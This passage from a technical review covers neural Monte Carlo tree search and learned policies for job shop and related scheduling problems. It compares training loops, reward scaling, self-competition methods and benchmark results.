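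### The AlphaZero training loop

AlphaZero trains its networks on the results of its own searches. For scheduling, the loop runs as follows:

1. The program schedules a batch of instances with the guided search. At each decision it stores the state and the share of visits that each action received.
2. When a schedule is complete, the program computes its score $z$ and attaches it to every state stored along the way.
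3. It trains the networks on a sample of the stored data.
4. It returns to step 1 with the updated networks.

The training step minimizes the loss

$$L = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $v$ is the value network's estimate, $p_a$ is the policy network's probability for action $a$, and $\pi_a$ is the share of visits that $a$ received. The first term pulls the value estimate toward the score that the schedule achieved. (Some programs use the search's own estimate instead of $z$.) The second pulls the policy toward the search's visit shares. The last keeps the network parameters $\theta$ small, with a strength set by $\lambda$.

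In the first example, the visit counts for A, B and C after thirteen simulations are 12, 1 and 0, so their targets are 0.92, 0.08 and 0. Training moves the priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 toward these targets. The method relies on the search improving on the policy that guides it. If it does, each round gives the policy a better target to learn from, which in turn improves the next search.

REINFORCE learns only from the final score and must spread the credit over every decision in the schedule. The AlphaZero loop gives the policy a separate target for each decision, but it takes a lot of computation because every decision in every training schedule requires many simulations. DeepMind used more than 5,000 specialized processors to train AlphaZero. Most of the teams in the review that reported their hardware used only equipment that an ordinary organization could afford, and a few used laptops.

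### Training first and searching later

A program can also train its networks without tree search and add the search only when it has a real instance to schedule. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) notes that AlphaZero's search works with any policy and value networks trained on the same environment, for example with PPO. Another option is supervised learning, in which the networks learn to copy a heuristic's decisions.

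Most of the earlier scheduling studies that Kemmerling, Abdelrazeq and Schmitt (2024) describe in *Solving Job Shop Problems with Neural Monte Carlo Tree Search* train their networks before the search. For example, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2020) trained a policy with PPO to schedule jobs on parallel machines, then used it to make the choices in the rollouts of a tree search. According to Kemmerling and colleagues, the number of simulations in that study depended on the size of the problem.

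PPO trains the policy to choose good actions on its own, while the AlphaZero loop trains it to propose actions that the tree search can still reject.

### Sheet metal: imitation followed by the loop

*Sheet-Metal Production Scheduling Using AlphaGo Zero* (Rinciog, Mieth and colleagues, 2020) used supervised learning first and then the AlphaZero loop. The factory in this problem cuts parts from metal sheets, bends them, and assembles them into products with due dates. Several parts can share a sheet, and the cutting time depends on the combination, so the cutting time is known only after the program chooses the parts. The score is the total value of the products minus lateness penalties and the cost of the material, including waste.

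The team first trained a network to copy a rule that puts the earliest due date first, until it matched the rule's decisions 90% of the time. Then they ran the AlphaZero loop for 254 rounds, which took about five days on 12 processor cores and two graphics cards.

After the imitation stage alone, the rule still had the best average score and the most wins in a small test. After the loop, the guided search outperformed the rule on 80 instances. Kemmerling and colleagues call the improvement marginal, and the method was slow, taking about 150 seconds to schedule one instance. The test instances had at most 70 parts, while real plants handle hundreds.

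The search was also very small, with only six simulations before each decision. Early in a schedule there can be dozens of parts to choose from, so most never got a simulation, and the network's prior largely decided which did. Unguided tree search with the same six simulations had the worst average, although it found the best schedule in 7% of the final tests. Rinciog and colleagues left comparisons with a solver or a genetic algorithm for later work.

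### Testing the design choices

Studies of neural MCTS usually present one finished design, so it is hard to tell which parts matter. In their review, Kemmerling and colleagues find that guided searches tend to beat both unguided searches and policies without search, but they warn that this could be due to publication bias.

The 2024 study tested the parts systematically on the job shop. At each decision, the program picks a job and schedules its next operation at the earliest possible time, using a gap between operations already scheduled if one is long enough. The reward, given at the end, is minus the optimality gap, so calculating it requires knowing the optimal makespan in advance. This is possible in an experiment but not in a factory. All the networks were small and simple.

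The first experiment trained 24 versions of the program on 6 × 6 instances, one for every combination of four design choices. The choice of which nodes to evaluate had the largest effect. When the program evaluated only the leaf where selection ended, the average gap was 30–40% regardless of the evaluation method. When it also ran a rollout from each new child, the average gap fell below 5%.

One possible reason is the initial value estimate given to new child nodes. If it is zero, as in AlphaZero, each new child looks as good as a perfect schedule, because the reward for a perfect schedule is also zero. The search then wastes simulations correcting these estimates.

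Running rollouts from every child is slow, so Kemmerling and colleagues tried a faster alternative called value initialization, in which the value network gives each new child a starting value and the program runs a rollout only from the leaf. This matched the quality of evaluating every child and took much less computation. The network's estimates are good enough to guide the early search, and the rollouts correct them later.

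The team trained 2,160 versions with value initialization, covering every combination of five selection formulas, four expansion thresholds, four search budgets, three evaluation methods and nine weightings of the loss. With an expansion threshold of 0.8, for example, the program adds actions from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to 0.8. The table shows the average effect of some of these choices on the optimality gap, in percentage points. A positive number means worse schedules.

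| Change | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Value network instead of random rollouts | +14.7 |
| Policy rollouts instead of random rollouts | +0.1 (not significant) |
| Expansion threshold of 0.5 instead of all actions | +14.8 |
| Expansion threshold of 0.8 instead of all actions | +5.6 |
| PUCT instead of UCT, both with $C = 1$ | +0.5 (not significant) |
| 100 simulations per decision instead of 10 | −4.0 |
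| 200 simulations per decision instead of 100 | −0.7 (not significant) |

Of AlphaZero's two main changes to the search, the prior in PUCT made no measurable difference here, and replacing rollouts with the value network made the results much worse. Rollouts guided by the policy were no better than random ones and needed many more network evaluations. On such small instances, random rollouts already cover the possibilities well.

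The number of simulations per decision mattered far more when scheduling a new instance than during training. Programs trained with few simulations did almost as well as those trained with many, as long as they had enough when scheduling. Training can therefore use fairly little compute, and a planner can decide later how long to let the search run.

The study also found that, without search, policies from the AlphaZero loop were generally worse than PPO policies. With ten or more simulations per decision, they were better in programs that used rollouts, so each kind of policy did better in the role it was trained for. The PPO policies may have put too much probability on a few actions, since among the programs from the AlphaZero loop, only those whose policies spread probability fairly widely achieved the best results.

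For 15 × 15 instances, the team trained a smaller set of programs with ten simulations per decision. Policy rollouts now did better than random ones on average, especially with few simulations, so learned guidance may become more useful as the search space grows. The value network still did much worse than either. The table gives the average optimality gaps as percentages.

| Method | 6 × 6 | 15 × 15 |
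|---|---|---|
| Best neural MCTS program | 4.1 | 17.9 |
| Shortest processing time | 16.1 | 26.9 |
| Longest processing time | 21.7 | 37.7 |
| PPO policy without search | 16.7 | 33.5 |

These results show that search can compensate for a weak policy, but they are weaker evidence for combining search with learning. The PPO policy performed worse than the shortest-processing-time rule at both sizes, so it was a poor example of what learning can do. It also built only one schedule per instance, whereas a search with 200 simulations at each of 36 decisions runs thousands of rollouts. A fairer comparison would have sampled thousands of schedules from the PPO policy and kept the best.

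Learning also did not clearly improve the schedules over search alone. In the first experiment, the programs with neural guidance did no better than those without it. Runarsson and colleagues' unguided search came within 1.4% of the optimum on a different set of random 6 × 6 instances. The benefit of learning was value initialization, which reduced the computation needed for the search.

### Recent policies that use no tree

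Most of the best learned schedulers of 2026 don't use tree search. They either build a schedule in one pass or start with a complete schedule and improve it.

ReSched, the policy of Xiao and colleagues, belongs to the one-pass group. It can also build 100 schedules by sampling actions from its probabilities and keep the shortest, which is the simplest way to use extra computing time to get better schedules.

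*CoRS* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes one-pass scheduling faster. Most learned policies recompute their whole internal description of the shop after every decision, although little has changed. CoRS reuses the description for several decisions but updates the list of permitted actions after each one, so its schedules remain valid. When it recomputed the description every five decisions, it ran 2.5 to 3.4 times as fast as earlier policies on randomly generated instances.

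Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Memory-Enhanced Improvement Heuristics for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling*, trained a policy called MIStar to improve complete schedules. Each move takes an operation on the critical path and inserts it elsewhere, possibly on another machine. The policy proposes several moves, and the program tries them in parallel and applies the best one. A memory of earlier schedules and moves helps it avoid returning to the same schedules.

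All three teams tested their methods on 40 flexible job shops that Johann Hurink and colleagues published in 1994. The table also includes DANIEL, which is an earlier one-pass policy, and OR-Tools, the Google package that contains CP-SAT. "Best of 100" means the shortest of 100 sampled schedules. The gaps for DANIEL and CoRS are calculated from the average makespans that Jiang and colleagues report.

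| Method | Gap (%) | Seconds per instance |
|---|---|---|
| DANIEL, one pass | 10.5 | 0.9 |
| CoRS, one pass | 10.5 | 0.2 |
| ReSched, one pass | 10.2 | – |
| DANIEL, best of 100 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| CoRS, best of 100 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| ReSched, best of 100 | 5.0 | – |
| Hand-written improvement rule, 100 moves | 3.1 | 26 |
| MIStar, 100 moves | 2.6 | 20 |
| MIStar, 400 moves | 2.4 | 85 |
| OR-Tools | 0.2 | 1,397 |

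The run times come from different computers, so they are only a rough guide. A single pass of DANIEL took 0.9 seconds in tests by Jiang's team and 0.5 seconds in tests by Wang's team.

On these instances, the three one-pass policies produce schedules of nearly equal quality, and sampling 100 schedules roughly halves the gap for each. Improving a finished schedule reduces the gap further, but most of that gain doesn't depend on learning. MIStar starts from schedules sampled with DANIEL, which had a gap of 5.4% in Wang's tests. A hand-written rule that always takes the best available move reduced the gap to 3.1%, and the learned policy reduced it by only another half a percentage point.

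The quality of the starting schedule can matter more than the improvement method. Xiao's and Wang's teams both used the same randomly generated 15 × 10 instances, in which an operation's processing time varies widely between machines. The best of 100 DANIEL schedules was on average about 39% longer than the schedule OR-Tools found in up to half an hour. MIStar reduced this gap to 23.5% after 400 moves. ReSched reached 18.1% in a single pass and 9.8% with 100 samples. Neither team reports starting MIStar from ReSched's schedules, which would be the obvious next step.

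The ranking of the newest policies is uncertain because published results conflict. Jiang and colleagues compared several policies under the same time limit on easier 15 × 10 instances. After four seconds, CoRS had an average makespan of 154.6, compared with 156.9 for ReSched. But the gaps reported in ReSched's own paper imply an average of about 153 in a single pass on instances of the same type and size, and 148 with 100 samples. The two teams may have trained or run ReSched differently, and only an independent test could show which policy is better.

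### Solvers and genetic algorithms

Older methods are still hard to beat when a minute or more of computing time is available. On ten flexible job shop problems that Paolo Brandimarte published in 1993, MIStar's makespans were 3.0% above the best known after 76 seconds. A genetic algorithm from 2019 reached 1.6% above in 58 seconds, and OR-Tools reached 1.0% above in about 24 minutes.

Learned methods look better on large instances, where solvers run out of time. On random instances with 40 jobs, 10 machines and widely varying processing times, the best of 100 ReSched schedules was on average 7.6% shorter than the schedule OR-Tools found in half an hour. MIStar's schedules were 7.3% shorter after about five minutes.

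Wang and colleagues also tested shops with up to 1,500 operations, where the pattern didn't always hold. At three of the four sizes, OR-Tools, given an hour per instance, found better schedules than MIStar, which ran for 11 to 16 minutes. At 100 × 10, MIStar's schedules were 11% longer than those from OR-Tools.

At the fourth size, 50 × 30, OR-Tools found no valid schedule within the hour. Wang's team presents this as strong evidence for MIStar, but almost any dispatching rule can build a valid schedule for such a shop in seconds, and a planner could give that schedule to the solver as a starting point. The result shows a weakness in how OR-Tools handled these instances, but provides little evidence about the best schedule a solver could reach from such a start.

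*BOLT* (2026) compares these options for flexible job shops where transport between machines is also limited. On instances with 80 modules, the best of 64 schedules sampled from its learned policy beat a solver given an hour by 8.6%. Sampling the 64 schedules took three to seven minutes per instance. A genetic algorithm given one minute did better than a single pass of the policy but worse than the best of 64. Given ten minutes, it beat the best of 64 on instances with 50 modules.

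### What tree search could still add

Neural MCTS is meant for cases where a planner has more time than a single pass needs but too little for a solver. Kemmerling and colleagues point out that real shops often have some time for each decision, and that the amount varies. Tree search can use whatever time is available, but so can sampling, local search and genetic algorithms.

In principle, tree search should use computing time better than sampling. Sampled schedules are independent of one another, so if the policy makes the same early mistake in 90 out of 100 schedules, most of the computation is wasted. A tree stores the results of earlier simulations, which the search can use to avoid the mistake. But the program has to repeat the search at every decision, so a long schedule leaves few simulations for each one. Tree search is also harder to run in parallel than sampling, because it needs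 the results of one simulation before it chooses the next.

Neither the sheet-metal study nor the one with 2,160 programs compared tree search with sampling from the same policy under the same time limit, so they cannot show which effect is larger. Their results are also hard to compare with those of the newest policies because the test instances differ. At 15 × 15, the best neural MCTS program had a gap of 17.9% on instances where the shortest processing time rule had a gap of 26.9%. ReSched had a gap of 15.7% on instances where the same rule had a gap of 54.8%. Neural MCTS therefore removed a third of the rule's gap, and ReSched removed about 70%. This crude comparison suggests that a well-designed policy can reduce the gap more in one pass than tree search can with a simple network.

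Recent Gumbel versions of AlphaZero try to make the search more efficient by changing how it picks actions. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they are especially attractive when only a few simulations are practical. This is usually the case in scheduling, where six simulations per decision already took two and a half minutes per sheet-metal instance.

Tree search may be more useful in dynamic shops. A policy trained in advance has to handle every situation it might meet, while *DyRo-MCTS* uses a policy as its prior and searches from the shop's current state. It can also use the time until the next decision to examine a few urgent choices rather than a complete schedule with hundreds of operations.

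## How the search scores a finished schedule

A finished schedule yields a number, such as its makespan, and how good that number is depends on the instance. A makespan of 12 would be impossible for one set of jobs and poor for another. The programmer therefore has to convert the number into a score that means roughly the same thing across instances. AlphaZero doesn't need this conversion in chess because it scores every win as 1, every draw as 0 and every loss as −1.

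### Why the scale matters

The simplest score is minus the makespan, or minus the cost if the objective has several parts. It ranks any two schedules correctly, but it can still mislead the search. In the three-job example, let the cost be the makespan plus 1.1 times C's tardiness:

| Order | Cost |
|---|---|
| CAB | 12.0 |
| ACB | 12.1 |
| ABC | 13.4 |
| CBA | 14.0 |
| BCA | 15.3 |
| BAC | 17.6 |

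Suppose the times are in hours, the exploration constant in UCT is $\sqrt{2}$, and the first three rollouts produce ACB, BCA and CBA. Starting with job C now looks bad, so the search concentrates on schedules that start with A. But C's exploration term keeps growing, and within 20 simulations the search returns to C, where it can find the best order, CAB.

Measuring the same times in minutes multiplies every score by 60 but leaves the exploration term unchanged. C's only score is then −840, and A's average cannot fall below −804. The exploration term would need more than $10^{280}$ simulations to make up even that difference of 36, so in practice the search never finds CAB.

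A larger constant would fix this instance but might be wrong for the next. *MARS* (Kurkure, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tree search for supercomputer queues that adjusts the constant to the range of values in the tree. Most other programs keep the constant fixed and rescale the scores.

### Bounds and ranges

Kemmerling and colleagues scored each schedule by its gap to the known optimum, which a factory does not have. A program can use bounds instead. If no schedule can be shorter than $LB$ and none needs to be longer than $UB$, the score

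$$r = \frac{UB - C_{\max}}{UB - LB}$$

always lies between 0 and 1.

With loose bounds, this score barely separates good schedules from worse ones. Suppose a shop has 15 jobs and 15 machines, and its operations last 50 units on average. The total work is 11,250 units, and a good makespan might be 1,230. If the upper bound is the total work and the lower bound is 1,000, lengthening that schedule by 10% lowers its score by only 0.012. A value network would have to be extremely accurate to detect that difference.

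Another option is to use the best and worst results found during the search. Seify and Buro (2020), in *Single-Agent Optimization Through Policy Iteration Using Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, do this separately at each node. If $q_a$ is the average result of action $a$ at a node, and $q_{\text{low}}$ and $q_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest averages among the node's actions, they replace $q_a$ with

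$$\tilde{q}_a = 2\,\frac{q_a - q_{\text{low}}}{q_{\text{high}} - q_{\text{low}}} - 1.$$

The best action at the node then has a value of 1 and the worst −1, with no need to know any bounds. The method was tested on SameGame, a puzzle in which the player clears groups of colored blocks.

The formula scales average costs to the same range, however small the differences between them. If a node has two actions with average costs of 12.75 and 13, their values become 1 and −1. Seify and Buro acknowledge that this can make the search exploit the action that currently looks best too heavily. They suggest using the best and worst individual results as the limits instead of the best and worst averages, which brings the values closer together.

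### A flexible job shop with transport

*Scheduling a Flexible Manufacturing System* (Pennings, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, shows how much trouble the scale can cause. The thesis schedules a flexible job shop where a few vehicles carry material between machines. An AlphaZero-style search selects an operation, a machine and a vehicle at each decision, using policy and value estimates from a graph neural network.

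Pennings began with bounds from a heuristic, but they were not tight enough, and the value network distinguished poorly between good and bad schedules. Pennings then examined several adaptive methods and found a flaw in each.

One of them rescales results at each node and passes the rescaled numbers up the tree. In the three-job example, BCA is the better of the two orders that start with B, so it would get the top score within that branch. When that score reaches the root, B looks as good as C, although BCA costs 15.3 and CAB costs 12. Seify and Buro's version avoids this by passing up the raw results and rescaling them only when it chooses an action.

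Another method compares each result with a moving average of all recent results. The average result changes with the number of operations already scheduled, so the baseline drifts and the value estimates become inconsistent.

Pennings settled on a single range for each instance, in which the best schedule found anywhere in the tree scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The program stores the raw makespans and recalculates the scores whenever the range changes.

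During training, AlphaZero stores only the states it passes through on the way to a finished game or schedule. In chess, about half of these states belong to the losing side, but a scheduler always picks the best schedule it has found, so every stored state gets a score of 1. A network trained on this data learns to give every state a high value. Pennings therefore also stored the rejected alternatives at each decision, with their average scores, and gave more weight to those with more visits. The training scores then covered a wider range, closer to the range that occurs during a search.

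The final program still performed poorly. With 3,000 simulations per decision, it beat a simple heuristic on all but one of the chosen benchmark instances, but on only one instance was its makespan close to the best known, which a hill-climbing method had found. The search itself worked, since 1,200 simulations per decision improved on the policy's own schedule in all 30 test instances. The value network failed because the search rarely reached the end of a schedule from an early decision, so the network trained largely on its own estimates and errors could persist.

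The thesis cannot show how much of this was due to the scoring, because training was slow, the graphics processor was idle about 80% of the time, and the problem was harder than an ordinary job shop. The same design found optimal schedules on very small instances.

### Averages and maxima

Even with well-scaled scores, the search needs a rule for combining the results from one branch. In the three-job example, with the same costs as before, random rollouts cost an average of 12.75 after A, 16.45 after B and 13 after C. A has the lowest average, but the best order starts with C. C's average is higher because half of its rollouts continue with B and cost 14.

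UCT corrects this if it runs long enough, because it also learns which job to put second. If a share $f$ of the visits to each branch goes to the worse second job, the average cost is $12.1 + 1.3f$ after A and $12 + 2f$ after C. Random rollouts have $f = 1/2$. UCT reduces $f$ as it runs, and C has the lower average cost once $f$ falls below 1/7. This may still take many simulations, since C's advantage is never more than 0.1.

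A program that ranks branches by their best schedule has no such delay. It prefers C as soon as it has seen CAB.

Seify and Buro argue that single-player programs should also choose their moves differently from AlphaZero, which picks the action with the most visits. In chess, choosing by visits protects against a move that looks strong only because the search has not yet found the opponent's reply. Without an opponent, the program can achieve any result the search finds, so they pick the action with the highest value and train the policy to copy that choice alone. With unlimited simulations, the most visited action would also have the highest value, but with fewer simulations the two can differ.

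Their argument is sound for the best result found but weaker for averages, as the example shows. *DyRo-MCTS* reports the opposite for shops where new jobs keep arriving. In its experiment, choosing the most visited action worked significantly better than choosing the one with the highest average. A few lucky rollouts can inflate the average of an action with few visits. The experiment did not test choosing by the maximum, which is also less useful in such a shop because new jobs may arrive before the shop can carry out the best schedule.

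### Wins and losses against past results

A program can avoid the problem of scale by turning scheduling into a contest with its own past. Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Ranked Reward*, keep a list of recent results and take a percentile of them, such as the 75th, as the threshold $r_\alpha$. A new result $r$ then becomes a win or a loss:

$$z = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r > r_\alpha \text{ or } r = 1,\\ -1 & \text{if } r < r_\alpha,\\ \pm 1 \text{ at random} & \text{if } r = r_\alpha < 1. \end{cases}$$

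The threshold rises as the program improves, so the program always has to beat a score close to the one it usually achieves. Ties are broken at random because, if a tie counted as a win, the program could earn the full reward by repeating its usual performance.

Counting wins instead of averaging costs can change which action looks best. Suppose the threshold in the three-job example corresponds to a cost of 12.1. After A, a random rollout either ties or loses, for an average score of −0.5. After C, it wins or loses with equal probability, for an average score of 0. The win-or-loss score therefore favors C, while the average cost favors A. The win-or-loss score ignores the size of a win, so CAB's 0.1 advantage over ACB counts as much as a far larger one would.

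Laterre and colleagues tested the method on bin packing, the task of fitting boxes into the smallest possible container. Their raw score was the size of an ideal container with no wasted space, divided by the size of the actual one. The table shows the average raw score of the trained networks without tree search.

| Score used in training | 2D, 10 items | 2D, 50 items | 3D, 10 items | 3D, 50 items |
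|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.762 |
| Wins, 50th percentile | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.838 |
| Wins, 75th percentile | 0.926 | 0.952 | 0.903 | 0.816 |
| Wins, 90th percentile | 0.950 | 0.958 | 0.871 | 0.817 |

Ranking helped a great deal on three-dimensional problems but made little difference on two-dimensional ones. A threshold at the 75th percentile gave the fastest progress in training, but the 50th did as well or better on most of these tests. With a high threshold, the program wins so rarely at first that it gets little feedback.

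These instances were also unusually favorable, because each was cut from a solid square or cube, so a perfect score was always possible, and all were about equally hard. When difficulty varies, an optimal result on a hard instance can count as a loss and a poor result on an easy one as a win. Production schedules vary a lot in difficulty because the mix of orders changes.

One remedy is a separate threshold for each instance. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero, to maximize picture quality within a size limit. They compared each new result with a moving average of past results for the same video and size limit. If both respect the limit, the one with better picture quality wins. Otherwise, the one with the smaller violation wins.

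The program therefore needs no penalty weight to trade quality against size. Mandhane and colleagues had tried adjusting such a weight during training, but this approach was hard to tune and never gave a reasonable solution. With the win-or-loss score, videos were on average 6.28% smaller than with the standard method at the same quality. The same comparison would suit a strict due date, with two schedules compared on lateness first and then on makespan if both are on time. It requires the same instances to come up repeatedly in training.

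### Planning against a past policy

Whatever the threshold, it is a single number, which tells the search nothing about how the earlier result came about. Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems*, instead let the program watch its past self build a schedule. Their method, Play-to-Plan, works as a two-player game:

1. Both players receive a copy of the same instance and take turns to add one operation to their own schedules. Neither can affect the other's schedule.
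2. The learner chooses its operations by tree search. The opponent is the best earlier version of the policy and simply takes its most probable action.
3. When both schedules are complete, the shorter one wins. A tie goes to whoever moved first, and the program assigns the first move at random.

The value network takes both partial schedules as input and estimates which player will win. It doesn't have to predict a makespan, so the scale of the instance matters much less. On a hard instance, a long schedule can still win if the opponent's is longer.

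The search inside the game is Gumbel AlphaZero, a version designed for small numbers of simulations. At the root, it samples a few candidate actions and repeatedly drops the weaker half. It then improves the policy by

$$\text{logit}'(a) = \text{logit}(a) + \sigma\big(\hat{A}(s,a)\big),$$

where the logits are the network's outputs before their conversion to probabilities, $\hat{A}$ is the estimated advantage of the action, and $\sigma$ is an increasing linear function. Actions that are better than average become more probable. If the estimates are correct, the new policy is at least as good as the old one.

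Improving at the game should also improve the schedules, and Pirnay and colleagues prove a result that supports this. Let $V^{\pi}(s)$ be the expected final reward of the learner's policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and $V^{\mu}(s')$ that of the opponent's policy $\mu$ from its own state $s'$. Since the players do not interact, the expected difference between them is

$$V^{\pi,\mu}(s,s') = V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\mu}(s').$$

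The opponent's part is the same whatever the learner does next, so it cancels out when the learner compares its actions.

In the three-job example, with minus the makespan as the reward, a random policy has values of −10, −11.5 and −13 after A, B and C, and −11.5 overall. The advantages of the three jobs are therefore 1.5, 0 and −1.5. If the policy is compared with an opponent whose schedule takes 11 units, the expected differences are 1, −0.5 and −2, with an average of −0.5, so the advantages are unchanged. A change that improves the policy against this opponent therefore also improves it on the original problem.

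The proof covers the difference between the two rewards, but Play-to-Plan trains on wins and losses because small differences are hard to predict late in training. As the ranked reward example shows, wins and losses can rank the first jobs differently than the reward difference does. Pirnay and colleagues warn that a program could get better at beating itself while its schedules get worse. To prevent this, they regularly run the current and past policies on a fixed set of instances and replace the opponent only if the current policy has the better total reward.

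In the greedy variant, the learner assumes the opponent always takes its most probable action, so the program can compute the opponent's whole schedule in advance. In the sampled variant, the search draws the opponent's actions at random from its policy. This encourages exploration early in training, but the tree branches much more and each simulation needs an extra network evaluation.

The comparison used Taillard's job shop instances, ten of each size. All the programs trained for 20,000 episodes, and the single-player versions had twice as many simulations per decision as Play-to-Plan. The table gives average optimality gaps in per cent.

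| Method | Simulations | 15 × 15 | 20 × 20 | 30 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-player, predicts the makespan | 100 | 29.0 | 27.5 | 34.4 |
| Single-player, learns from search values 20 steps ahead | 100 | 66.0 | 123.0 | 114.6 |
| Win or loss against a single number | 100 | 17.8 | 191.9 | 222.1 |
| Play-to-Plan, sampled | 50 | 16.6 | 22.0 | 32.3 |
| Play-to-Plan, greedy | 50 | 18.4 | 21.3 | 30.6 |
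| Policy from greedy Play-to-Plan, no search | – | 20.3 | 23.9 | 34.6 |

The better variant of Play-to-Plan beat the plain single-player version by 12.4 percentage points on 15 × 15 instances, but only by 6.2 on 20 × 20 and 3.8 on 30 × 20. At the two smaller sizes, even the policy without search did better than the plain version with 100 simulations.

The most informative comparison is with the version that competes against a single number, the makespan that the past policy reached on the same instance. Because the instance was the same, differences in difficulty could not distort the result. This version nearly matched Play-to-Plan on the smallest size, but on the other two its schedules were about three times as long as the best known, far worse than those from simple dispatching rules. A win-or-loss score is therefore not enough by itself, and seeing the opponent's partial schedule apparently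 kept Play-to-Plan's training from collapsing.

The results in the table come from a single random seed. Play-to-Plan also came out ahead in a shorter test with four seeds at the two smaller sizes. It did better on the traveling salesman problem too, where a program must find the shortest tour of a set of cities. With 100 cities, the greedy variant's tours were 3.2% longer than the optimum, compared with 17.7% for the best single-player version.

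Newer policies do better than the scheduler by Pirnay and colleagues, who were not trying to build the strongest one. ReSched, for example, has smaller gaps at 15 × 15 and 30 × 20 without search.

Two members of the team, Pirnay and Grimm, later dropped tree search and the value network. In *Self-Improvement for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), they sample many solutions to each random training instance, keep the best and train the policy to imitate it. Picking the best only requires ranking solutions to the same instance, so the instance's scale and difficulty don't matter at that step. To avoid wasting samples, the program never draws the same solution twice, and between rounds it raises the probability of solutions that were better than expected. Pirnay and Grimm report that the method beat the best learned job shop schedulers of the time by a wide margin.

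### Jobs that have not arrived yet

All these scores assume that the shop will carry out the finished schedule. In a dynamic shop, new jobs arrive and change the schedule before the shop has completed it, so the shop will probably follow the plan for the next hour but not the later part.

*DyRo-MCTS* addresses this by changing the score. The search still plans only for jobs already in the shop, because simulating possible new ones would make the tree too large. But among otherwise similar schedules, the score favors those that keep machines busy early. New jobs can't use the time a machine has already spent idle, and the work it could have done in that time may still be waiting when they arrive.

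The method keeps PUCT's exploration term and replaces the average score $q(s,a)$ with

$$\mathcal{E}(s,a) = \alpha\, q(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\,\rho(s,a).$$

Here $q$ measures low tardiness, $\rho$ measures low early idleness, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Both are averages over rollouts, scaled so that the worst result found in the tree scores 0 and the best scores 1. Before scaling, the idleness score of a schedule is

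$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_{m}\int_0^T \min\!\left(0,\ \frac{t}{\beta}-1\right)\mathbb{I}_m(t)\,dt,$$

where $T$ is the makespan and $\mathbb{I}_m(t)$ is 1 when machine $m$ is idle at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. Idle time costs most at the start and nothing after time $\beta$. With the chosen value of $\beta = 800$, a machine that stands idle for the first 100 time units costs 93.75, while one that stands idle from 700 to 800 costs only 6.25.

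The tests simulated a shop with ten machines and random job arrivals. The first 1,000 jobs warmed up the shop, and the tests measured the tardiness of the next 5,000. Four kinds of policy guided the search: random choice, ten hand-written dispatching rules, policies from deep reinforcement learning, and rules from genetic programming, which evolves formulas for ranking jobs. The search ran 100 simulations per decision, with $\alpha = 0.6$. The table gives the mean tardiness at two levels of machine utilization.

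| Guiding policy | Utilization | No search | Plain search | With idleness term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85% | 920 | 500 | 434 |
| Hand-written rules | 85% | 674 | 485 | 434 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85% | 609 | 460 | 426 |
| Genetic programming | 85% | 442 | 404 | 392 |
| Random | 95% | 3,242 | 2,388 | 1,873 |
| Hand-written rules | 95% | 2,268 | 1,734 | 1,436 |
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 2,012 | 1,555 | 1,346 |
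| Genetic programming | 95% | 1,380 | 1,300 | 1,219 |

Plain search improved every policy, and adding the idleness term improved each one further. The term helped more in the busier shop, where a backlog is harder to clear. With the genetic programming rules, it reduced tardiness by another 3% at 85% utilization and 6% at 95%. The guiding policy still mattered a great deal. In the busy shop, the genetic programming rules without any search did better than plain search guided by reinforcement learning.

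A separate experiment tracked results as jobs arrived, averaged over 1,000 simulated shops. Plain search was ahead for about the first 600 arrivals, then fell further and further behind until the test ended after 5,000. In a test with only a few hundred jobs, it would have wrongly looked like the better method. Plain search reduces tardiness among the current jobs by postponing other work, which later becomes a backlog.

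The search is fast enough for most factories, taking about 0.02 seconds per decision with 100 simulations and 0.2 seconds with 1,000. The idleness term improved on plain search in most of the settings tested. It made results worse only when $\alpha$ was close to 0 and $\beta$ was large, so that the term dominated the score but barely differed between actions.

As a side effect of the scaling, the amount of tardiness that offsets a given amount of idleness changes from one decision to the next, although $\alpha$ stays the same. If every schedule in the tree has a tardiness between 100 and 101, that one unit counts for as much as a range of 100 units would at another decision. The results suggest that this does little harm on average, but a manager could not read $\alpha$ as a fixed trade-off between tardiness and idleness.

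### Changing the score without retraining

Keeping machines busy can delay later jobs. On a supercomputer, for example, a large job may need thousands of processors at once, and it may never start if small jobs take every processor as soon as it becomes free.

The scheduler that Kurkure and colleagues built can deliberately leave processors idle until there is room for such a job. It simulates the effects of different queue orders for 15 seconds before each decision and uses no trained network, so an operator can change its goal by changing the score. They tested two scores. One is the share of the machine in use. The other is

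$$\frac{1}{1 + \overline{W}},$$

where $\overline{W}$ is the average wait of the jobs started so far in the simulation.

The experiments replayed a year of jobs from each of two supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory, Theta and Polaris. On Theta, the wait-time score reduced the average wait of small jobs by 79% and of medium jobs by 83%, compared with the laboratory's scheduling rule. It also lowered utilization by leaving processors idle more often. The utilization score kept Theta fuller in the 48 hours before planned maintenance, which requires the machine to be empty by a fixed time. On Polaris, the utilization score made little difference because too few jobs were waiting to fill the machine.

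The wait-time score rises much less for the same saving when waits are long. Cutting the average wait from 2 hours to 1 raises the score by 0.17, while cutting it from 11 hours to 10 raises it by less than 0.01. The average also leaves out jobs that have not started by the end of the simulation, so the search can improve its score by leaving a large job in the queue. This may help explain why the largest jobs mostly waited longer than under the laboratory's rule.

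## Sparse and dense rewards in training

Even a well-scaled score is available only when the schedule is complete. A 15 × 15 job shop takes 225 decisions, and a 100 × 20 one takes 2,000. The learning algorithm has to use that single score to determine which decisions were good, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

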